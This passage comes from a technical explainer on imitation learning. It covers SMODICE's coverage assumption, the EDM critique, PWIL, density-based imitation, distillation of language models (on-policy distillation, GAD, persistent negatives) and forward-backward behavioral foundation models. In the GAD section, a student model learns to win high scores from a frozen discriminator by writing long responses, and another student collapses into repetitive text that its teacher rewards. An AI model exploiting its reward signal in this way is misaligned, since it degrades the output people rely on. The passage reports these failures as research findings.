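The designer still has to choose a divergence for the second term. KL worked better on three of the simulated bodies, but its formula can be numerically unstable, so Ma and colleagues used χ² on the other tasks. They suggest monitoring the policy's training loss to choose between the two divergences without new trials.

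### Why missing coverage cannot be repaired

SMODICE's theory assumes that the other recordings include every state the demonstrator visits. Without this *coverage*, the ratio ρ_E/ρ_O has a zero in the denominator. More training cannot fix this, because the recordings lack the information needed to estimate the ratio.

Suppose the demonstrator spends 1% of its time on a bridge, and a million independent samples from the other recordings never include it. With 95% confidence, the bridge's share of those recordings is below about 3 in a million, so the ratio of the demonstrator's share to theirs could be anything from about 3,300 to infinity. A discriminator will return a finite number, but that number depends on the network and its regularization rather than on evidence.

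Knowing the ratio would not help much either, because SMODICE learns actions by weighting recorded ones, and none were recorded on the bridge.

Recordings that cover the demonstrator's states are not always enough. Suppose some recordings stay in room A, others stay in room B, and the demonstrator walks from A to B. The state ratios are finite because the recordings cover both rooms. But no recording shows how to get from one room to the other, so the second term in SMODICE's bound is infinite for any policy that makes the trip. Another problem is that the recorded next states may no longer be correct if the environment changes. Robust offline methods try to address this.

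### Can demonstrations alone reveal the learner's occupancy?

In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) proposed EDM, a method that uses only demonstrations, for places such as hospitals, where trials can be dangerous. They claimed that it minimizes a divergence between the demonstrator's occupancy and a model of the imitator's.

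EDM's network gives each action a score f(s,a), and the policy is π(a|s) = e^{f(s,a)}/Σ_b e^{f(s,b)}. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so cloning does not determine the overall level of the scores. EDM uses this level to model how often the agent visits each state:

$$q(s) \propto \sum_a e^{f(s,a)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log\pi(a\mid s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log q(s)].$$

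The first part of the loss is ordinary cloning. The second trains q to give high probability to the demonstrator's states.

In *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (2021), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues object that q need not be related to the policy's actual occupancy, because occupancy depends on the dynamics and the formula for q does not include them. In the icy road example, the same policy spends all its time on the road when it is dry but only half its discounted time there when it is icy, yet q is the same in both cases. Making q match the demonstrator therefore does not make the learner's visits match the demonstrator's.

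The second objection is that sharing parameters between π and q can make the policy worse. Swamy and colleagues construct a case with two states, two actions and one parameter θ. The second action scores θ in the first state and θ/2 in the second, and the first action scores zero in both. The demonstrator has θ = 1, so it chooses the second action 73% of the time in the first state and 62% in the second.

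At θ = 1, q gives the first state a share of 58%. If the demonstrator spends a different share of its time there, EDM's loss pushes θ away from the correct value, however many demonstrations there are. For example, if the demonstrator spends all its time in the second state, minimizing the loss gives the second action a probability of 45% in that state, whereas cloning would give the correct 62%.

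A more flexible network could avoid this error by shifting all the scores in each state until q fits, without changing the policy. But with unlimited data, the extra term would then have no effect on the policy. In either case, EDM does not force the learner's actual visits to match the demonstrator's.

Swamy and colleagues thank the EDM researchers for acknowledging the notational issue in a blog post. The original EDM paper had already conceded part of the first objection. It says the policy and the state model are no longer linked through the dynamics, only through shared parameters, and calls this "the price we pay". It defends sharing parameters as multitask learning, since modeling the states may help the network represent the policy.

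That is a reasonable explanation for EDM's results with few demonstrations. Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM on four simulated tasks with 1 to 15 trajectories, and it matched or outperformed cloning and ValueDICE. On intensive-care records with four treatment choices, EDM predicted the clinicians' choice 72.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for cloning and 70.7% for ValueDICE. The medical test measured agreement with recorded decisions, so it does not show that the policy would visit the same states or help patients.

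### Fixing the reward before training

Developers who can run trials but want to avoid a discriminator can instead derive a reward from the demonstrations in advance. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, do this with an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Calculating the exact distance requires pairing all of the learner's steps with the demonstrator's, which is only possible at the end of an episode. Their method, PWIL, makes the pairs as it goes:

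1. At the start of each episode, mark all demonstration pairs as unused.
2. After each step, match the learner's state-action pair to the nearest unused demonstration pair.
3. Give a reward that falls exponentially with the distance between them, and mark the demonstration pair as used.

This version assumes that the episode and the demonstrations have equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, PWIL divides pairs into fractions.

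Suppose the demonstrator visited positions 0 and 4 meters along a line, and the learner visits 2.5 and then 5. PWIL matches 2.5 to 4, the closer position, so it must match 5 to 0, for an average distance of 3.25 meters. The best pairing would average 1.75 meters. The greedy choice can therefore make a good run look worse than it was, but it never underestimates the distance. It also discourages the agent from waiting at one good position, since each visit uses up the nearby demonstration pairs.

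With one demonstration on Humanoid, PWIL consistently scored over 7,000, which requires running. A policy that only stands scores about 5,000. PWIL also finished ahead of DAC on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, although DAC learned faster on the last two and did better on Reacher.

PWIL depends on a suitable distance between state-action pairs. Dadashi and colleagues divided each input by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, which gives a small but important object no more weight than any other input. For a door-opening task with camera images, they had to learn a distance first. PWIL's rewards are also always positive, so, like GAIL's, they can encourage longer episodes.

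Another approach is to estimate the demonstrator's density. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, use the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log\rho_E] + H(\rho_\pi),$$

where H(ρ_π) is the entropy of the learner's occupancy, which is larger when its visits are more spread out. Their method, Neural Density Imitation, first fits a model of log ρ_E to the demonstrations. It then uses that model as a fixed reward and adds terms that encourage varied visits.

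The agent needs the entropy term to match the demonstrator's distribution. If the demonstrator spends 60% of its time at A and 40% at B, the density rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, so an agent that maximized only these rewards would always choose A. With entropy included, always choosing A scores −0.51, while matching the 60/40 split scores zero, the maximum.

One way to fit the density is *score matching*, which learns the *score*, the direction and rate at which log density rises as the state or action changes. Diffusion models learn the same quantity at several noise levels. Score matching doesn't require the constant that makes the probabilities total 1, which is usually very hard to calculate. Leaving it out shifts every reward by the same amount, which doesn't change the best policy in tasks of fixed length. If episodes can end early, however, the shift can make ending them more or less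 attractive, so absorbing states are again worth using.

The occupancy entropy is also hard to calculate, so Kim and colleagues maximize a lower bound on it. Maximizing this bound favors random actions and varied states that are still predictable from the previous state. The density model is the weaker part of the method when demonstrations are few or have many dimensions. An untrained policy also starts far from the demonstrations, where the density model had no training data and its reward may guide the policy in the wrong direction.

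### An early comparison with equal tuning

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared adversarial and non-adversarial methods with the same code and tuning budget, and recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. Their comparison predates SMODICE and did not include ValueDICE, IQ-Learn or PWIL, so it does not show which of those four methods works best. The table gives average returns over five training runs, rounded to whole numbers.

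| Method | Adversarial? | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | – | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | No | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | No | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| RED | No | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | No | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |
| GAIL | Yes | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | Yes | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | Yes | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |

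GMMIL did best overall. It rewards a state-action pair for being similar to the demonstrator's pairs and, optionally, penalizes similarity to the learner's own. RED uses a network trained on the demonstrations to reward familiar pairs, and DRIL rewards actions on which several cloned policies agree. RED and DRIL did badly on HalfCheetah, so the results support GMMIL and cloning more than non-adversarial methods in general. GMMIL used over 10 GB of memory, about ten times as much as the others.

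The reinforcement learning algorithm may have limited every method except cloning. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used PPO, which scored only 536 on Walker2D, less than half the demonstrator's score, even when it trained on the true reward. Before giving up on the discriminator, a developer with an unstable GAIL run could therefore try one of the off-policy algorithms that Orsini and colleagues tested.

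## Applying the method to language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing a response is also a control task. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which takes the demonstrator's place. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, which is behavior cloning with log loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the same loss by estimating forward KL from tokens the teacher sampled.

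### What changes when the environment is text

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token after text that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. This mismatch is covariate shift, though the language model literature usually calls it *exposure bias*. If the teacher would not have written 1% of the student's tokens, the probability of writing 329 tokens, a typical response length in the experiments below, without such a mistake is 0.99^329, or about 4%. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) describes writing as a random process over *prefixes* (partial responses), and notes that fine-tuning directly constrains only the prefixes of the reference answers.

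The dynamics, however, are known exactly, because the next state is the old text with one token added. Practice takes computing time but no robot or simulator, and the dynamics never change as they do on an icy road. There is also only one way to reach each prefix, so a student that matches the teacher's distribution of complete responses also matches its distribution of prefixes and next tokens. This preserves the order of events, which was lost on the ring of 12 positions. These advantages apply only within a single response. If the model uses tools or talks with a person, part of the text comes from outside the model, and the dynamics are unknown again.

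The student cannot infer from the dynamics alone what the teacher would write after one of the student's mistakes. Whether the student can recover from a mistake still depends on the task. The student cannot delete a token, but it can often correct a wrong calculation in the next sentence.

### When the teacher's probabilities are visible

If developers can read the teacher's token probabilities, they can use *on-policy distillation*:

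1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens, after the same preceding text.
3. Each token earns the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

As in DAgger, the teacher gives feedback on states that the learner reached, but a teacher model can score a whole response at once.

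Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show how this minimizes reverse KL. After a prefix h, the divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T) = \sum_a \pi_S(a\mid h)\log\frac{\pi_S(a\mid h)}{\pi_T(a\mid h)} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}[\log\pi_T(a\mid h)] - H(\pi_S).$$

Minimizing the reverse KL is the same as maximizing the expected reward log π_T(a|h) plus the student's entropy. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" the student assigns "4" and "5" a probability of 50% each, while the teacher assigns them 90% and 10%. The reward minus the student's log probability is then log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for "4" and log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for "5". The average is −0.51, the negative of the reverse KL.

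Adding up these divergences along the student's own responses gives the reverse KL between the two distributions of complete responses, so the method doesn't require a discriminator. In practice, each update treats the student's prefixes as fixed, so it rewards a token for its own probability under the teacher but not for the text it leads to.

Cui, Yan and colleagues trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a teacher made from the same model by reinforcement learning. On three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the student did not appear to solve any new problems. For each problem that only the trained student had solved within 256 attempts, the researchers gave the original student 768 more attempts and checked the solutions by hand. No problem remained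 that only the trained student could solve. Distillation did make correct answers much easier to obtain, which is useful when someone wants an answer in one attempt.

With a different teacher and student, training collapsed. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote such text, yet it scored the student's long, repetitive responses more favorably than the student's other responses. The loss fell smoothly throughout, much as GAIL trained stably on the tabletop game but produced a poor policy. Excluding responses that hit the limit from training raised average accuracy by about 3 points, and fine-tuning the student first also helped.

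### When only the teacher's text is visible

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text. Even when the probabilities are available, a teacher and student that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare token by token. *Generative Adversarial Distillation* (GAD), from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, therefore uses a discriminator, as GAIL does. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole response y to prompt x a score r(x,y). It learns to minimize

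$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_T)-r(x,y_S)\big),$$

where y_T and y_S are the teacher's and student's responses to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference into a probability. Training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, and train the discriminator alongside it.
2. Have the student write eight responses to each prompt.
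3. Use the discriminator's scores as rewards. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, subtracts the average score of the eight responses, divides by their standard deviation, and makes the better responses more likely.
4. Train the discriminator on the teacher's response paired with each of the eight, then return to step 2.

Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with responses from GPT-5-Chat. They compared GAD with fine-tuning on the same responses. For testing, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt, then rated both that answer and the student's. A score of 50 means that the student's answer was rated as good as GPT-4o's. "Other prompts" are the averages over Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, three test sets not used in training.

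| Student | LMSYS, fine-tuned | LMSYS, GAD | Other prompts, original | Other prompts, fine-tuned | Other prompts, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

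Fine-tuning barely helped the Qwen students on other prompts, while GAD improved every student. The largest GAD student scored slightly above the teacher's 51.7 on LMSYS, but length may explain part of the gain. Its responses averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned student, and the judge was told to consider the level of detail. Human raters also chose GAD's responses over those of the original or fine-tuned model more than half the time in almost every comparison.

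The discriminator has to keep training as the student changes. When Ye and colleagues trained it on a fine-tuned student's responses and then froze it, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores from it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. A discriminator that is too strong also hurts training, as in control. Replacing the 3B student's discriminator with a 7B one lowered the student's LMSYS score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could then easily recognize the student's responses. *TAD* (2026), which uses a similar discriminator to train robot policies, starts from a student fine-tuned on different demonstrations, so its student may also be easy to recognize early in training.

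### Persistent negatives

GAD trains its discriminator only against the current student's responses, known as the *negatives*. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that this makes the reward shift as the student changes. Suppose the student often invents facts, and training pushes it toward unhelpful refusals instead. The discriminator is then trained on refusals and hardly any invented facts, so later updates can erase what it had learned about invented facts. The student can then return to inventing facts without a reliable penalty.

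Their remedy is to keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher response and student response. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator needs no extra training. The student still learns only from its current responses.

The choice of negatives affects the reward through a density ratio. For a given prompt, the best possible score is log(τ(y|x)/q(y|x)) plus a constant, where τ is the teacher's distribution and q is the distribution of negatives. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher writes a good type of response 80% of the time and a bad type 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. Using only current responses as negatives gives the good type a lead of log 16, or 2.77. If the student recently wrote each type half the time, an equal mix of old and current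 responses gives q = (0.35, 0.65) and reduces the lead to 2.01. The reward therefore reacts less to a temporary change in the student. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change that scales all the gaps between scores by the same factor, so the choice of negatives matters only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores.

The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student in the example now matches the teacher exactly, but the pool still contains equal numbers of both types. The good type then keeps a lead of 0.77, which pushes the student past the teacher's 80%. The bias should be small if the student changes slowly, because the pool covers only about 16 training steps. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate, but their proof assumes that the pool reduces random error by more than the squared bias.

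DAC's replay buffer also mixes in samples from past policies, but only to reduce the number of trials needed. Ma and colleagues mix them in to keep the discriminator stable and, unlike DAC, don't reuse old responses to train the policy.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as students, about 192,000 GPT-5-Chat responses, and three judges that had no part in training. Averaged over the same four test sets, students trained with persistent negatives scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than those trained with GAD, depending on the student and judge. They scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons, though the comparisons share prompts and are not independent. In one run of 748 updates, the number of times the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% dropped from six to one. This is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the two students were also writing different responses.

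### Does matching help on unfamiliar prompts?

Ma and colleagues also reran GAD and fine-tuning, and GAD did better in 16 of 18 comparisons on the three test sets outside LMSYS, by an average of 1.25 points. The two exceptions had the same student, Qwen, and the same judge. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, trained smaller students on LMSYS prompts, and GAD did better in 19 of 21 such comparisons. Its average lead was 1.1 points with Doubao-Seed-2.0 as the teacher and 0.4 with GPT-5. For Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 in the original paper, though the judge and the length of training differed. GAD's advantage over fine-tuning on unfamiliar chat prompts is therefore fairly consistent but small.

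Cui, Zhu and colleagues trace part of GAD's weakness to its discriminator, which learns to separate the teacher from the student but not the student's responses from one another. They prove that, for a given average student score, GAD's loss is lowest when all of the student's responses get the same score. GRPO then divides tiny differences in score by a tiny standard deviation, which turns noise into a strong training signal. In about 8.5% of GAD's groups, the spread in scores was less than 15% of the overall spread. Adding a penalty for such narrow groups and widening the larger gaps raised the 3B student's LMSYS score from 48.4 to 50.2.

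A simpler method may work as well as GAD. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects one response per prompt from the original student, briefly fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses, and then trains it to prefer the teacher's response to its own old one. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 settings, although Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the GAD paper. Training the 7B student took about 4 hours instead of 40. Replacing the old responses with newer ones during training lowered the scores, so continual feedback on the student's current behavior may not explain most of GAD's advantage.

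When the teacher's probabilities are visible, the advantage over fine-tuning can be larger. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), where the same model is both teacher and student, on-policy distillation scored 89% on questions about new facts, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. The gap was wider on out-of-distribution questions.

Matching the teacher on familiar tasks can also make a student worse on harder ones. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with teachers produced from the same model by reinforcement learning. The students reached 97% of the teachers' scores on familiar benchmarks, but on harder ones they scored 8.6 points below the original model, and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Some of this loss follows from how the researchers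 grouped the benchmarks, because they counted a benchmark as unfamiliar only if at least one of these teachers scored lower on it than the original model. But a student trained with a larger teacher that generally outperformed the original model still ended 3.0 points below its starting level. The loss disappeared when the researchers combined a stronger teacher with broader training data. They compared distillation with reinforcement learning, so these results do not show that fine-tuning would have done better.

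In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher's abilities transferred much better when the student came from the same base model. After training on English mathematics problems, these students came close to their teachers on Chinese problems, longer problems and even programming. A stronger teacher from a different base model helped less, and mostly on problems like those in training. Teachers that shared a base model with their students also passed on weaknesses. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and training on mathematics alone lowered the student's science score. This fits the losses Wang and colleagues saw with teachers that had themselves got worse. GPT-5-Chat does not share a base model with the Qwen and Llama students, so GAD's gains on chat prompts are a poor guide to how much of the teacher's ability they would pick up in other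 areas.

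## Pretraining an agent before any task is named

Every method so far needs a new training run for each new task. A behavioral foundation model avoids this by learning in advance, from unlabeled experience, which states many different policies lead to. It can then work out each policy's return under any reward.

### The successor measure

For a policy π, the *successor measure* is the expected discounted number of visits to x after the agent takes action a in state s:

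$$M^\pi(s,a,x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(x_t = x \mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi).$$

Here x is a state-action pair, or just a state if rewards depend only on states. Averaging M over the policy's starting states and first actions, then multiplying by (1−γ), gives the occupancy measure.

The value function Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Just as the overall return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, Q is a sum of rewards weighted by these visits:

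$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_x M^\pi(s,a,x)\,r(x).$$

In the original ditch example, a car that starts on the road makes 50.25 discounted visits to the road and 49.75 to the ditch. If the reward per step is 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch, the value is 50.25. If we later change the ditch's reward to −1, we can use the same visit counts to calculate the new value, 50.25 − 49.75 = 0.5, without driving the car again.

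This scores one policy under many rewards, but a new reward usually requires a different policy, with its own successor measure. Storing one for every policy is impractical. With 1,000 states and four actions, a single policy's table has 4,000 × 4,000, or 16 million, entries.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed compressing these tables into two functions that each return d numbers:

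$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,x) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)\,\rho_{\text{data}}(x),$$

where ρ_data(x) is the share of x in the pretraining data. The *forward* function F summarizes where an action leads if the agent then follows policy π_z. The *backward* function B summarizes the possible routes to x, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it. In the example above, with d = 100, one policy needs 800,000 numbers instead of 16 million, and all the policies share the same B.

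Substituting this product into the value function gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[B(x)\,r(x)\big].$$

The average on the right depends on the reward but not on the policy or the current state. Touati and Ollivier use it as the task vector z and let π_z choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z)ᵀz. If the factorization is exact, this product is the value of π_z under the reward that z stands for. The policy then always takes the best action according to its own value function, so no other policy can do better.

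Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to room L or right to room R, and stays where it ends up. At γ = 0.9, it makes 9 discounted visits to the room it chooses. Leaving out the junction, half of the data come from each room. The factorization is exact with B(L) = (1, 0), B(R) = (0, 1), F(left) = (18, 0) and F(right) = (0, 18). If L earns 1 per step and R earns 3, the task vector z is (0.5, 1.5). Going left is worth 18 × 0.5 = 9 and going right is worth 18 × 1.5 = 27, so the agent goes right. If someone swaps the rewards, z becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the agent goes left without further training.

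F doesn't depend on z in this example because the agent makes only one choice. In a longer task, the result of an action also depends on what the agent does next, so F needs z as an input.

### Training without rewards

The successor measure satisfies a simple recursion: the visits from the current pair are one visit to the pair itself, plus γ times the visits from the next pair. Training uses the corresponding temporal-difference loss, which compares each prediction with a later one:

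$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(x) - \gamma \bar F(s',a',z)^\top \bar B(x)\big)^2\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s,a)\big].$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the two networks, which keep the target steady. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a recorded transition (s, a, s′), an unrelated recorded pair x, and a random z.
2. Let π_z choose the next action a′ in s′.
3. Adjust F and B to lower the loss.
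4. If actions are continuous, also train a policy network to choose actions with a high FᵀB-based value, F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

Let m(x) be the current prediction FᵀB, and let m̄(x) be the copies' prediction from the next pair. The slope of the loss with respect to m(x) is ρ_data(x)[m(x) − γm̄(x)], minus 1 if x is the current pair. The slope is zero when m(x) equals γm̄(x), plus 1/ρ_data(x) at the current pair. This is the recursion divided by ρ_data, which is why the loss works. The second term of the loss accounts for the visit to the current pair directly. Without it, the loss would register that visit only when x happened to match the current pair, which almost never occurs in a continuous environment.

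### From a reward to a task vector

Given a function that scores states, the system averages B(x)r(x) over a sample of the pretraining data. This is also a form of regression. The usual version for behavioral foundation models chooses z so that features φ of each state reproduce its reward:

$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^\top z - r(s))^2\big], \qquad z = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r].$$

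If the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the inverse matrix is the identity and z is the average of φr. FB training includes an extra loss that pushes B toward this form.

Some tasks need no samples, such as reaching a known goal g, for which the system can use z = B(g). Subtracting a multiple of B for forbidden states makes the agent avoid them, and adding B for two goals sends it to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier showed all of this in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. With enough dimensions, FB reached single goals about as reliably as agents trained specifically to reach goals.

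### What the guarantee covers

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F, B and the policies satisfy their defining equations exactly, π_z is optimal for every bounded reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, an average error of ε in FᵀB leaves the return at most 3ε/(1−γ) below optimal. At γ = 0.99, that is 300ε, while the return cannot exceed 100. The quantity that FᵀB approximates averages 100 over the data, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below about 0.3% of that.

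An exact fit is not achievable in most environments. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that it needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 100 squares with four actions needs 400, and a continuous environment needs infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. But those may be rewards that nobody wants, and Touati and Ollivier argue that 2n dimensions are enough for navigation on an n-dimensional grid.

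A more realistic guarantee is that the policies are optimal for rewards in the *span* of the learned features if training succeeds. These are the rewards that equal φ(s)ᵀz for some z.

Whether FB training converges is also an open problem. F predicts where π_z leads, but π_z chooses its actions using F, so each update to F changes what F has to predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence fails for this reason. In an environment with only three states and three actions, FB still had small errors after 100,000 training steps, including a KL divergence of about 0.01 between its policies and the best ones.

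Their alternative, *one-step FB*, predicts visits under the policy that collected the data, so the target stays fixed. In the same environment, its errors fell below one in ten million. The agent then chooses the best action, assuming that the data-collecting policy takes over afterwards. This may fall short when a task needs several rounds of improvement, but one-step FB scored higher than FB in 8 of 10 benchmark domains. It scored 645 on a four-legged body, compared with 246 for FB, and 379 on a two-legged one, compared with 400 for FB.

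### Too few features, or the wrong ones

Suppose the agent at the junction has only one feature, with B(L) = B(R) = 1. Rewards of (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give z = 2, so the agent cannot tell which room is better. Rewards of (1, −1) give z = 0, as if there were no task. Adding a second feature solves this.

An agent with too few features tends to blur nearby places together. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, while one with 75 dimensions represented the goal's position much more sharply.

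Adding features does not help if none of them describe what the reward depends on. If the features capture only a robot's position and speed, no choice of z can express a reward for keeping a cup upright. Touati and Ollivier suggest training B on the variables that future rewards are likely to depend on. In their Ms. Pac-Man experiment, B received only the player's position, while F still used the whole screen. This makes the features more useful for the expected tasks but somewhat less useful for unexpected ones.

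### Experience that is too narrow

FB learns from whatever data it receives, and Touati and Ollivier say that it does not solve exploration. A common source of data is *random network distillation* (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so rewarding the agent for prediction errors leads it to visit new states.

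ExORL is a benchmark built on data from such exploration programs. Its test tasks include making a two-legged body stand, walk, run and flip, and making a robot arm reach four targets (*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, 2023). Developers compute the rewards for these tasks only after pretraining.

An agent trained on narrow data overestimates actions that are missing from the data. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 50, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, which averages about 65. The training targets for earlier states then use this inflated estimate, so the error spreads.

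*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* attributes FB's poor results on small or uniform datasets to this overestimation. It proposes conservative versions of FB that lower the predictions for unrecorded actions, and these do better on such data. They seem to do almost as well as FB when the data are good. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), FB scored 661 on the two-legged body with the full RND dataset, and the two conservative versions scored 653 and 659.

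### Newer ways to learn features

An older approach, *successor features*, first chooses features φ and then learns the discounted sum of these features that each policy will collect. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) found that the results depended heavily on the choice of φ, and that FB, which learns its features together with its predictions, did best overall.

*TD-JEPA* (2025) also learns both together, but it predicts future features directly instead of visits to individual states. Its policies are optimal for rewards in the span of those features, again assuming successful training. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with FB, using ordinary least squares to find z. TD-JEPA had the higher average return on 20 control tasks with simple simulated bodies (614 to 553), but FB succeeded more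 often on OGBench, a benchmark of mazes and object manipulation (40.8% to 32.6%).

Such rankings are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues found earlier results inconsistent and reimplemented the methods. Their version of FB scored 2 on OGBench's single-cube tasks, where Tu and colleagues report 50.4%. That difference is larger than most differences between methods, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing a method.

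Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, tried a simpler way to get φ. Their method, RLDP, trains a network to predict the features of the next few states from the current features and the recorded actions. Prediction alone has a trivial solution: if every state has the feature vector zero, the predictions are perfect, but the features cannot express any useful reward. Training did not go that far, but on RND data the features of different states became steadily more alike, which narrows the span. RLDP therefore adds a penalty:

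$$\lambda\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top] - I\,\big\|^2,$$

which is zero when the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. A weight of λ = 0.01 was enough to stop the drift.

Jajoo and colleagues report that RLDP matches or beats more complex methods and still works on narrow data where those methods fail. One likely reason is that RLDP learns features only from recorded actions, so overestimated values for unrecorded actions cannot distort them. Its second stage still trains policies that may choose unrecorded actions, so overestimation remains a risk there.

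### Objectives that need random behavior

Ordinary FB produces essentially deterministic policies, which are enough to maximize a reward but not to meet every objective. For example, an agent with one state and two actions that is asked to try both equally often should choose at random, but FB only offers policies that always take the same action.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for entropy during pretraining. The length of z controls how random the policy is, from uniform at length 0 to nearly deterministic close to 1. For an objective that is not a sum of rewards, such as matching a distribution, the system samples many values of z, predicts the occupancy of each policy and keeps the best. A test in a simple two-dimensional environment used 1,024 sampled values and a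 separate generative model to predict the occupancies. Soft FB scored 0.90 on pure exploration, compared with 0.37 for FB, and both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards.

They also tested how well both methods matched a noisy demonstrator on the two-legged body. Soft FB reduced the KL divergence between state-action occupancies from 9.40 to 1.48, but between state occupancies only from 5.35 to 5.25. Nearly all the improvement here was in how the agent chose its actions, although in the other three environments the state divergence also fell by about 1. The generative model adds computation to pretraining, but without it, soft FB's exploration score in the simple environment was only 0.49.

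### Why least squares can choose the wrong policy

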